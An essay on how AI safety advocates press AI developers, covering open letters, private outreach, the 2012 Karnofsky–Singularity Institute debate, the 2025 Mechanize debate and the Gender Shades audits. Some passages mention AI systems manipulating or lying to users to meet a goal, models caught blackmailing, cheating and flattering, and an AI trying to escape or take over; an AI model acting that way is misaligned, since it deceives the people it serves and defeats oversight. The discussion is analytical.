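# How AI safety advocates challenge AI developers: public debate, open letters and private contact

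## Who the critics are, how they reach developers, and how to judge success

Since the early 2010s, people who worry that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm have tried to change how the companies that build it behave. They have argued with those companies in print, gathered signatures, asked executives to defend their plans, talked to staff in private and protested outside offices. Some companies have changed course afterwards, but showing that the critics caused a change is usually much harder than showing that it happened.

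A "developer", which people in the field often call a "lab", is any company that trains or builds AI systems, from a startup to Google DeepMind, whose parent company is worth well over a trillion dollars. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, closed a funding round in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Four months later, Fortune's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026) gave a valuation two and a half times as high.

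A safety advocate is a person or group outside a developer's management that presses the developer to reduce the risks of its AI. Some are researchers at universities or at nonprofits such as METR, which tests advanced models. Others run campaign groups such as PauseAI, or fund this work. Former employees also count, as do current employees when they act independently of management.

The critics disagree with one another. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes their own field had made. Common answers included supporting the leading companies, which fed a race between them, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause in AI development. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old and influential critic of the whole enterprise, was available for interview, so opinions probably vary more than the interviews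 show.

### Why the two sides are so close

Many critics and developers entered the field the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI around 2000, and many of today's prominent AI researchers credit his writing with drawing them in, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. In the early 2010s, people who shared his concerns took jobs at DeepMind, which could offer more money and research time than a university. Researchers also organised together. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) links a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 to one at Asilomar in January 2017, which led to principles that several thousand AI researchers signed.

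Money and family ties connect members of the same small group. In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The foundation's *OpenAI general support* (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky now works there and led the latest revision of its safety policy.

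Developers have also begun to give money to advocates. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at up to $37.8 billion based on the February figures. That is nearly ten times the total ever granted by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so the reporting on these ties comes from within the same funding network. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the company's own support for Public First Action, an advocacy group that promotes AI safeguards, had reached $40 million.

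The two sides also read and write on the same websites, mainly LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and they know each other. Transformer doubted that anyone could find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area who had no close friends or partners in the same office or at a leading lab.

All this gives critics access that campaigners in other industries rarely have. An outsider can message the person who designed the safeguard they are criticizing and get a reply the same day. Safety researchers at the companies can make the case internally, and according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* they have won substantial computing power for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

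The same ties discourage criticism. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers think they must work in industry to study the most advanced models. Researchers who think so have a reason not to antagonise a future employer. Current staff face a more direct obstacle. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said this influenced which projects people took on.

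Funding may compromise the independence of outside reviewers. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 recommends that companies commission independent reviews of their safety claims from bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has himself pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do these reviews. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, does take money from large labs. Several other nonprofits, including MIRI, had published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

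### The channels

Advocates use "inside game" to mean seeking change through access and cooperation, and "outside game" to mean seeking it through public pressure. Until about 2023, most AI safety advocates played the inside game, and they still argue about how far to move away from it.

Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), draws on his experience of both outside and inside advocacy in *The invisible side of AI governance*. Outsiders can say what they believe, including about extinction, while insiders watch their language and settle for small improvements because they want to be consulted again. He thinks an advocate can risk a blunt, one-off briefing with a member of parliament, since there are hundreds of others to try. In a ministry where three or four connected people matter, the same briefing can end the advocate's access to all of them. Charbel is writing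 about governments, but a developer is more like the ministry in this respect. He also warns that inside advocacy is often, but not always, invisible. Employees who sign a public protest, for example, are insiders acting in public.

Critics do most of their work through five channels. A *written debate* is an exchange of essays, posts and comments about whether a developer's plan makes sense. Its readers are few and expert, and often include the developer's own researchers. Writing takes time and leaves the critic exposed, since any mistake stays online under the critic's name. The developer can answer point by point, answer only the weakest point, or leave the matter to employees who write in a personal capacity. Such an employee may reply that confidential information supports the company, which the critic cannot check.

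In an *open letter*, named signatories publicly ask a developer, a government or the public for something. It reaches journalists, legislators and the developer's staff, who may find old colleagues among the names. Signing takes little effort and carries little risk for most people (employees are the exception), so a letter can collect thousands of names, but each name is weak evidence of conviction. Organisers need wording that everybody will accept, and the request tends to get vaguer as the list gets longer. An executive can respond by praising the concern and ignoring the request.

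*Private outreach* is contact with a developer's staff, leaders or board that neither side publishes at the time. It reaches one person or a handful. It doesn't harm the critic's public standing, but it takes patience and limits what they can say publicly later, because a critic who publishes what they learned may not get another meeting. The developer can be frank, even about confidential matters, but it can also agree warmly and do nothing without outsiders finding out.

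A *call for justification* is a public request that a developer state its plan, evidence or reasoning in enough detail for others to check. The audience is mostly other specialists, plus any official who wants a standard to judge by. The critic must know enough to tell a good answer from padding, and may look hostile to people who control jobs and access. The developer can publish a full answer, publish a vague one, cite commercial secrecy or stay silent. Silence is more awkward than it would be after a demand to stop work, because the critic has asked only for an explanation.

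The most common document of this kind is the *frontier safety policy*, in which a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if its AI models reach certain capabilities. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain protections against misuse and theft are in place. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. Critics can quote these policies as a standard but can seldom enforce them, because the developer normally chooses the thresholds, runs many of the tests itself and can amend the text.

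A *campaign* is organised pressure that continues until the target concedes or the campaigners give up. It may combine protests, advertising, lobbying and appeals to customers or investors, so it reaches people who will never read a technical forum. It takes more of the critics' money and time than any other channel, and usually loses them the most access to the developer. The developer can wait it out, concede a part, question the campaigners' competence or spend against them, sometimes heavily. Transformer reported that a network of political funds called Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda.

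### Four questions, and one invented company

Whatever the channel, the same four questions help to judge the result.

1. What exactly did the critics ask for? Nobody can tell whether a company has met a request to "take safety seriously". A request to publish test results before each release can plainly succeed or fail.
2. What did the developer say, and what did it do? A promise, a published policy and a delayed product are different things, and the company may later withdraw any of them.
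3. How soon did it act?
4. What evidence ties the change to the critics, and not to competition, law or an accident?

Most claims of success are weakest on the fourth. In a hypothetical case, three hundred researchers publish a letter on 1 March urging a developer called Larkfield to adopt a frontier safety policy with outside testing. Larkfield publishes such a policy on 1 April. The organisers announce a victory, and the newspapers agree.

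The speed of the response can count for or against the idea that the critics caused it. A serious policy takes months to write, so one that appears within four weeks of the letter was probably in draft beforehand. At least six explanations fit the dates.

| What may have moved Larkfield | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The letter | The policy contains requests peculiar to the letter; drafts change after 1 March; internal messages discuss the letter before the decision |
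| Its own earlier plans | Drafts, job adverts or contracts with outside testers date from before March |
| Rivals or customers | Competitors that received no letter publish similar policies in the same months; large customers had begun to require one |
| A coming law | The policy follows the wording and deadline of a bill, and stops where the legal duty stops |
| An accident | The new safeguards address one recent failure, and the board met soon after it |
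| Someone pressing in private | Staff, directors or officials describe earlier talks; the text matches a memo more closely than it matches the letter |

These stories can all be true, so it is more useful to ask how much difference the letter made than whether it was "the" cause. Suppose Larkfield had a 20% chance of publishing a policy that month without the letter and a 30% chance with it. If letters never delay a policy, then of every 30 cases in which a policy appears after a letter, 20 would have happened anyway and the letter made the difference in 10. The organisers can then claim a third of the credit. In general, their share is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, where p₁ is the chance of the change with the letter and p₀ the chance without it. If a law due in June had already raised p₀ to 27% and p₁ were still 30%, their share would fall to a tenth, even though the letter, the policy and the dates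 were the same.

Nobody observes p₀. The nearest substitute is the behaviour of similar companies that received no letter, but it is a poor one because there are few such companies and they watch each other. Internal drafts and emails would be better evidence, but outsiders mostly see them through lawsuits, leaks or departing employees, which reveal only a selection. A public thank-you from the company is some evidence of influence, since executives seldom like to look as if they gave way. It is weaker evidence when the company is thanking friends whose goodwill it wants.

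The choice of request matters too. Charbel worries that outsiders neglect requests that are easy to grant, such as mandatory incident reporting, while they hold out for a moratorium. He measures his own success partly by how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. He reports an objection from Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI that officials adopt language they already found acceptable, so the count may show how much the advocate has adapted to them. This objection seems strong to me, and it applies equally to companies. The easier a request is to grant, the more likely it is that the developer would have done it anyway, so a granted request is weaker evidence of the advocate's influence.

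Credit can also go to the wrong advocate. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand home insulation, annoyed the public and declared that its direct action had failed. Researchers at Social Change Lab, who study protest movements, credit it with greatly raising the issue's profile, and they told Transformer that more moderate groups then gained ground and won real policy changes. Anyone who looked only at the meetings where officials agreed to those changes would have overlooked the roadblocks. Charbel partly accepts a similar point about AI, that press coverage opened many doors for insiders, but replies that "someone still had to walk through them".

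The surviving record is also lopsided, because everyone can see when a letter's request goes unanswered, but private successes are easy to miss. An adviser who persuades a company has good reason to keep quiet, since boasting would end the relationship, and the company can present the change as its own idea. Charbel puts 70% of CeSIA's work in this hidden category. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, he also warns funders that they may be underfunding such work because they can't see it.

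That may be right, but private failures go unseen too, so the known cases can't show that quiet persuasion works better than pressure. A commenter on Charbel's post who works on AI policy in France made the related complaint that invisible work attracts no criticism and doesn't put anyone's reputation at risk, so nothing corrects it when it is bad. The commenter also doubted that the outcomes Charbel had listed owed much to CeSIA. Charbel replied that he had never meant to claim credit for most of them, and edited the post to say that CeSIA had not been in the room for the vast majority.

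## Two written debates about an organisation's strategy: the Singularity Institute in 2012 and Mechanize in 2025

A written debate is easier to judge than private persuasion, because both sides leave dated texts that anyone can compare. In two such debates, in 2012 and 2025, critics told a small organisation that its whole strategy would probably make AI more dangerous. The 2012 debate was about a charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. Its director answered the critic heading by heading, and four years later the critic's foundation gave the institute half a million dollars. The 2025 debate was about Mechanize, a startup whose founders want to automate all work. They answered their critics by attacking a book and announced no change of course. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had defended the institute in the first debate, co-wrote that book.

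### A charity that hoped to build a safe superintelligence

The institute's staff expected somebody to eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. They thought it would pursue a "utility function", a rule that scores possible states of the world, and would be powerful enough to reshape the world to raise its score. Because human values are a tiny part of what a machine could aim at, they thought a carelessly chosen rule would be fatal. The institute worked on what it called "Friendliness" theory, a theory of how to choose a good rule. It hoped to build the first AGI itself or to give the theory to whoever did.

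Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and its followers kept asking him about the institute. In June 2010 GiveWell published his view that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, and he promised to explain later (GiveWell, 2010). In 2011, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, GiveWell talked with the institute's staff and with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's main donors.

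Karnofsky kept the promise in May 2012, when he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong. He had shown a draft to the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, also commented on a draft.

Karnofsky's first objection was that an AGI built to the institute's own plan would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the team had a formal argument that its machine's goals were Friendly and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. The programmers might have written down their values wrongly, or written them down correctly without noticing that they would lead to terrible results. The goals might also be fine but the machine's model of the world faulty. On the institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these could be enough for disaster, and nobody would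 have run an experiment first.

The second objection, which the two sides argued about most, concerned "tool AI", software that advises but does not act. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Both a tool and an agent begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data available. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, so that a person can decide. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act.

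Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or easily could, and he expected the same of AGI. He argued that a tool would have no motive to deceive its users, and that they could ask it how to build a safe agent, which would make the earlier theory unnecessary. The institute's writers had discussed an "oracle", an AI that answers questions from inside a sealed box, but they pictured it as an agent trapped by its makers. He found almost nothing from them on why AGI would have to be an agent.

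Karnofsky had already heard three replies in conversation. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code and would therefore become an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and produce a better tool. The second was that a tool would need to act to gather data. He suggested that it could take its data as fixed and report what further data would help. The third was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power over rivals. He said that such a person would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security to stop them.

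His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on many specific things all happening. He thought specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Some of the work reminded him of an attempt "to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He also saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He concluded that the institute would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would be to raise it.

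The rest of the post was about the institute's competence. Many readers remembered its mention of a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the institute's annual budget was $541,080. Supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. He rejected that argument and pointed out that the institute's leading figures rejected it too.

He advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money in a fund for later use. He also offered to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute had officially approved, and said that if they convinced him, he would probably try to raise money for it.

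### The replies

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (June 2012) addressed only the subject of tool AI. He first argued that building a safe tool would require people who could foresee what a piece of mathematics would do once it ran in the real world, and that building an agent would require the same skill. He compared them to a statistician who optimises sales for an orange company and could do the same for a banana company.

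He then argued that a tool has hidden dangers of its own. Google Maps does not examine every route, and a program that planned cures or inventions could examine only a minute fraction of the possibilities. It would have to settle for a good answer rather than the best one, and which answer it found would depend on how it searched as well as on what its user had asked for. He was more worried about how the program would present its results. The true reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no person can read. The program therefore has to select what to tell the user, and the programmers have to give it a rule for selecting.

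Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how such a rule could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and eliminates the disease at no cost. If the programmers instead reward outcomes that the user would call good, the program may achieve them by telling the user something false.

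He also rejected the charge that the institute had been negligent. He argued that Tool AI had not been the obvious answer for John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or the other pioneers he listed, and that each of his contemporaries favoured a different answer. He added that most software acts without human approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a trading program places orders. Finally, he argued that somebody should study these choices full time, just as Karnofsky studied charities full time.

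In response to the 90% estimate, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated but finite. In his view, a proof was never meant to guarantee safety, but failure was certain without one.

Karnofsky replied in the comments by supposing that someone could run a good approximation of AIXI, the researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. The program would work out its best course of action, print it in readable form and answer questions about the consequences. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry the plan out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that the formula would not allow this. AIXI scores only its own sensory data, so a programmer can tell it to seek a certain camera signal but cannot state a goal about the world beyond the camera.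 It also predicts by combining a huge number of programs, and the people reading the output would not know what any of them represented.

That exchange advanced the argument more than the two essays had. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to think that a powerful tool would not be safe by default and that someone would need to specify its purpose with great care, but he did not show that tools were as dangerous as agents. He answered the accusation of negligence with his point about McCarthy and Minsky, but that point has no bearing on which design is safer.

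Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) followed in July. He argued that the first objection depended on the second, because if tools needed the same experts, Karnofsky had shown only that Friendliness theory could reduce the risk without removing it, as the institute had always said. He added that even if the first six teams prudently built tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He answered the third objection with a shorter chain of reasoning: machines will eventually do most tasks, they will not necessarily do what people want, research can improve the odds, and it should start now. This argument does not require a sudden leap to AGI. The research team's job would include judging which work later developments might make obsolete.

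He gave more ground on competence.

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| The institute argues its case badly | Partly true; he listed newer and clearer explanations, and said that writing up hundreds of arguments takes money |
| Few impressive people endorse it | Generally true; the institute had not tried hard to find them and was starting to |
| It avoids tests of its own performance | It should test itself where it can, but commercial products would distract it, and forecasts thirty years ahead give slow feedback |
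| Its staff overrate their own rationality | They often had, himself included, and its leaders had run the organisation irrationally |
| Its activities do not match its goals | It needed supporters and a few million dollars a year before it could form a research team |
| It let someone steal a fifth of a year's budget | It had consolidated its bank accounts, three or four people now checked them, and it had won judgments for much of the money |

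Muehlhauser had compared the institute before September 2011 with its state at the time of writing in a long comment under Karnofsky's post. He wrote that it used to have no strategic plan, no working donor database and no list of its research problems, and that it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser, who had started as an intern in April 2011 and had felt uneasy then about asking people to donate, disagreed with him in front of the donors. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things," he wrote, adding that most of them were standard advice in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. Yudkowsky explained that he had meant that he lacked the ability to run the organisation and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

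Some readers were not satisfied. One summed up the July reply as an admission of faults plus a promise to improve. Another complained that the answer to every question was due in Yudkowsky's next series of posts, and a third found it unsettling that the research was still at an early stage after more than ten years.

### How much the critique changed

Muehlhauser's list is the best record of the institute's reforms. The changes on it date from between September 2011 and May 2012, before Karnofsky's post appeared, which is evidence against giving him much credit for them. The institute's bookkeeping, for example, would almost certainly have improved without the critique. Karnofsky had raised the missing endorsements and the lack of tests in an interview with the institute in 2011, so his earlier and quieter criticism may have helped a little. Muehlhauser credited handbooks and advisers. After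 he became director in November 2011, he telephoned the institute's advisers, and most of them told him that nobody from it had ever asked them for advice.

The post did lead to a public explanation of the institute's position on tools. Muehlhauser had conceded that no clear one existed before. Karnofsky also kept in touch with the institute. In October 2013 he, Amodei and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt met MIRI's leaders, and Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Karnofsky asking what each staff member was doing. He held a similar meeting in 2014.

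In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He gave the full history in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that a topic this important must have experts, and that if they did not endorse MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. He had guessed that the counterargument was the difference between tools and agents.

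Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns or afraid to look unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky had skimmed beforehand and thought very similar to MIRI's case, though clearer and more careful. He had expected experts to ignore or pan it, but Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right values. None of the machine-learning researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky read relied on the tool argument. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that there was no hidden counterargument and that no established field was expert in the question.

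He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which programmers train a system by rewarding successful attempts at a task. This method seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. And modern neural networks were much harder to inspect than the transparent programs he had imagined.

Karnofsky's account is unusually candid, and not very encouraging for anyone who hopes to win a debate by argument alone. He had read MIRI's own case at length in 2012 and was not persuaded. He says his view shifted when respected outsiders took much the same case seriously. The better writing in *Superintelligence* may also have mattered, since he had complained that MIRI's arguments were vague, but he cites the reaction to the book as well as the book itself.

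He came to support the cause much more than the institute, though he credited MIRI with better operations and a sharper focus. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) announced a grant of $500,000 but included serious reservations. The foundation's technical advisers thought MIRI's main line of research had less potential to reduce the risk than other directions. They also agreed that it would probably be of no use if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. The foundation made the grant anyway, partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of aligning AI with human values, partly because its research might improve, and partly to increase the supply of research. In a later appeal for donations, MIRI used its disagreement with these advisers to explain how its approach differed from others.

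### Mechanize and its critics

Reinforcement learning, which had weakened Karnofsky's confidence in tools, is central to Mechanize's business. In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left the research group Epoch AI to found the company. They planned to build tests, training data and simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise whole jobs and learn from reward. Their stated aim was to automate the entire economy, which they expected to bring explosive growth and much higher living standards.

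Safety advocates objected at once, mostly in forum threads and on social media. Many thought that Mechanize would speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe. Some doubted that anyone could automate ordinary jobs without also automating AI research, which would accelerate everything else. Another worry was that if nobody needs human labour, those who control the machines will have less reason to trade with people and more reason to take their property.

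Another complaint was about trust. Epoch had raised money from donors who cared about AI safety, and in February 2023 it was seeking funds to last until September 2025. Critics asked whether those donors had unknowingly paid to train the founders of an AI company. One critic asked whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks.

Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch, replied in the comments. He stayed at Epoch and said that its staff held a range of views. He had co-founded the group to gather evidence about AI, and that evidence had made him more sceptical of the risk. On balance he favoured faster development. He was not very worried about a violent takeover by AI, but he was worried about concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence. He added that people who disagreed with him still relied on Epoch's data. On X he was blunter and called his motive selfish. He wanted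 his friends and family to benefit, and he said a boom in ten years instead of twenty might make a big difference to the health of some older relatives.

Others defended the founders. One commenter, who worked at Anthropic, pointed out that Mechanize, unlike Anthropic, had never claimed an altruistic mission. A critic asked the three founders to explain in detail why their plan was beneficial and low in risk, and suggested an open debate. Other readers replied that the founders had explained their disagreements many times. Barnett in particular had been arguing with safety advocates on the same forum for years.

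Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) returned to the argument in November with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that they wanted to engage with people who said their work would destroy the world, but that the AI safety community had no standard argument or unifying text. They therefore chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recent book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, as the nearest thing to a canonical statement.

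Yudkowsky and Soares hold that today's training methods give AIs strange preferences that nobody intended, and that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training with evolution. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, and no observer could have predicted that it would produce peacocks' tails and a taste for ice cream.

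The founders' main reply is that this theory lacks evidence and is hard to test. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list episodes of blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism by AI models as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and his co-founders answer that these are familiar human behaviours. When AIs behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares say that this proves little, because companies train them to seem friendly. The founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Either generosity or a murder plot could explain the cookies, they argue, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

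They also think the comparison with evolution is wrong. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network, which is closer to how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too, so they conclude that training mostly produces what the trainers intend.

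Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity has only one try, since engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. Mechanize's founders expect that for years AIs will be like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. They say companies will find and fix faults during that time, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

### Whether the complaint holds

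Several readers of Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand for evidence. They argued that dangerous behaviour may not appear until a system is capable of it, so the theory predicts its absence in weaker systems. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by the LessWrong user S.K., similarly argues that an AI may never try to escape or take over if it does not know it could. S.K. considers Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate habit that makes his arguments look worse without making them false. Others responded to the point about gradual progress by arguing that years of practice on weak systems may help, but cannot show that the methods work on the first system that could succeed in taking over.

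Suppose testers have a 30% chance of catching a model in blackmail if the theory of alien drives is true, and a 10% chance if the rival theory is true. If they catch one, the odds in favour of alien drives triple. If they look and find nothing, the odds fall to 70/90, or about 78%, of what they were. So the founders are right that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot count the blackmail as evidence and give good behaviour no weight, though that weight may be small. But the founders' own best evidence, the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, does little to separate the two theories, because both predict that weak models will become more obedient as companies train them.

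The complaint that there is no standard argument is accurate. The objections raised in April 2025 alone concerned faster AI progress, lost wages, concentrated power and donors' trust, and answering one does not answer the others. But the founders had already been asked to explain why Mechanize's own work was beneficial and low in risk, and they did not need a standard argument to respond to that. The essay does not give this explanation. It discusses whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but says little about how Mechanize's simulated workplaces would affect the pace of AI or the people whose jobs they automate.

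The choice of book also made the founders' task easier, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim near-certain extinction, while a much smaller risk is enough for critics of Mechanize to make their case. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and one company's work raises it to 10.1%, the increase amounts to eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The founders could reply that the increase is smaller, or that earlier medical progress would save more lives than that. Refuting a prediction of near-certain doom does not address this disagreement, which is the one that matters for the company. The essay closes by conceding that AI poses real risks of the kinds already seen, such as flattery and cheating on tasks. Seven months after the launch, the founders still described critics as attacking work that the company was continuing.

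### What made the difference

Karnofsky had money to offer and a numbered list of claims, while Mechanize's critics had neither. There is evidence that his list prompted the Singularity Institute's reply, but not that the prospect of money prompted its reforms.

Karnofsky's list of objections shaped the replies. Muehlhauser followed its headings in order, conceding some points and disputing others. He marked three texts as the institute's authorised response and reported that together they used 13,940 of the 50,000 words on offer. Yudkowsky answered the one objection he thought required him personally. In 2025 the founders of Mechanize had no such list, and they said that was why they chose to respond to a book. Critics make it harder for their target to pick an easier opponent when they write one signed text whose claims can be answered separately and say what would change their mind.

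The need for money is only a plausible explanation for the institute's response. The institute needed donors, GiveWell's followers were asking about it, and Muehlhauser ended both his comment and his reply with a case for funding, so it would have had good reason to answer carefully and keep meeting Karnofsky afterwards. But the reforms had begun before Karnofsky published, no grant followed for four years, and Muehlhauser publicly disputed that funds had been the obstacle. Mechanize had private investors, so its critics could not threaten its income, and nobody knows whether it would have listened if they could.

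A third difference probably mattered more to the outcome than the other two. Muehlhauser shared Karnofsky's goal and already agreed with him about the organisation's failings, so he could accept most of the criticism of how it was run without giving up its purpose. Mechanize's founders had rejected their critics' main premise long before they started the company, and many of those critics would have been satisfied only by its closure.

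## Private notice before publication: the Gender Shades audits and the reporting of AI flaws

Before Karnofsky published his critique of the Singularity Institute, he showed its director a draft. People who find flaws in software often follow a stricter practice, in which they report the flaw privately to the maker, announce when they will publish, and leave time for a repair. In December 2017 two researchers did this with three companies that sold face-analysis software. The results are unusually easy to judge because the flaw was an error rate, which one of the researchers measured again the following August.

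### The first audit

The products guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research wanted to know whether the products worked equally well on everyone. Existing collections of test photographs were little help because most of the people in them had light skin. In one collection, only 14% had darker skin.

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they had many women in parliament and, together, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist decided which of the six skin types on a medical scale each face belonged to. The researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker", a group that included about 46% of the faces.

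In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from IBM, Microsoft (Gebru's employer) and Megvii, a Chinese company that sold its software as Face++. Microsoft's product was right 93.7% of the time overall, but all three products did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's mislabelled 34.7% of them, compared with 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

The researchers analysed the South African portraits separately to test whether poor image quality explained the gap. Portraits from the other African countries were generally less sharp than the European ones, but South Africa's were not, and its parliament also had the widest spread of skin types. On the South African portraits, Microsoft's product made no mistakes about men or lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

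### What the companies did

On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent all three companies the paper with company names removed and told them when it would become public. The New York Times reported the findings 52 days later, on 9 February 2018. Buolamwini presented the paper, which by then named the companies, at a conference on 24 February.

IBM acted fastest, releasing a new version 66 days after the notice, just in time for Buolamwini to present IBM's new results alongside her own. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and both attributed the problem to their training data. Megvii seems to have said the least, though nobody checked the Chinese press.

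*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported what the updates had achieved. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions on 21 August 2018. They also tested products from two companies that were not in the first audit, Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company. They had not given the portraits to any company, so none could simply have trained on their files, although the first paper described the test set well enough for a company to rebuild it.

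| Product | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

At the three companies in the first audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women in 2018 were about as high as the other three companies' had been in 2017.

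### How much the comparison proves

The table can't reliably show whether public naming lowered the error rates of the three named companies, mainly because it has no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, the two that weren't named. Nobody had tested their products on these portraits before, so their error rates might have been falling just as fast from a higher starting point. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how quickly those two products had improved.

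There were also only five companies. If naming made no difference and chance alone decided how they ranked in August 2018, the two unnamed companies would still take the last two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two companies out of five. This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it assumes the named companies were chosen at random. The auditors had picked those three partly for their market share and partly because anyone could try their products. They added Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had already responded publicly to the first audit.

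Kairos's founder knew about the problem and said he cared about it, yet the company's product still mislabelled more than a fifth of the darker-skinned women. A company may work harder when the published results are about its own product, or Kairos may have needed more time because it was small.

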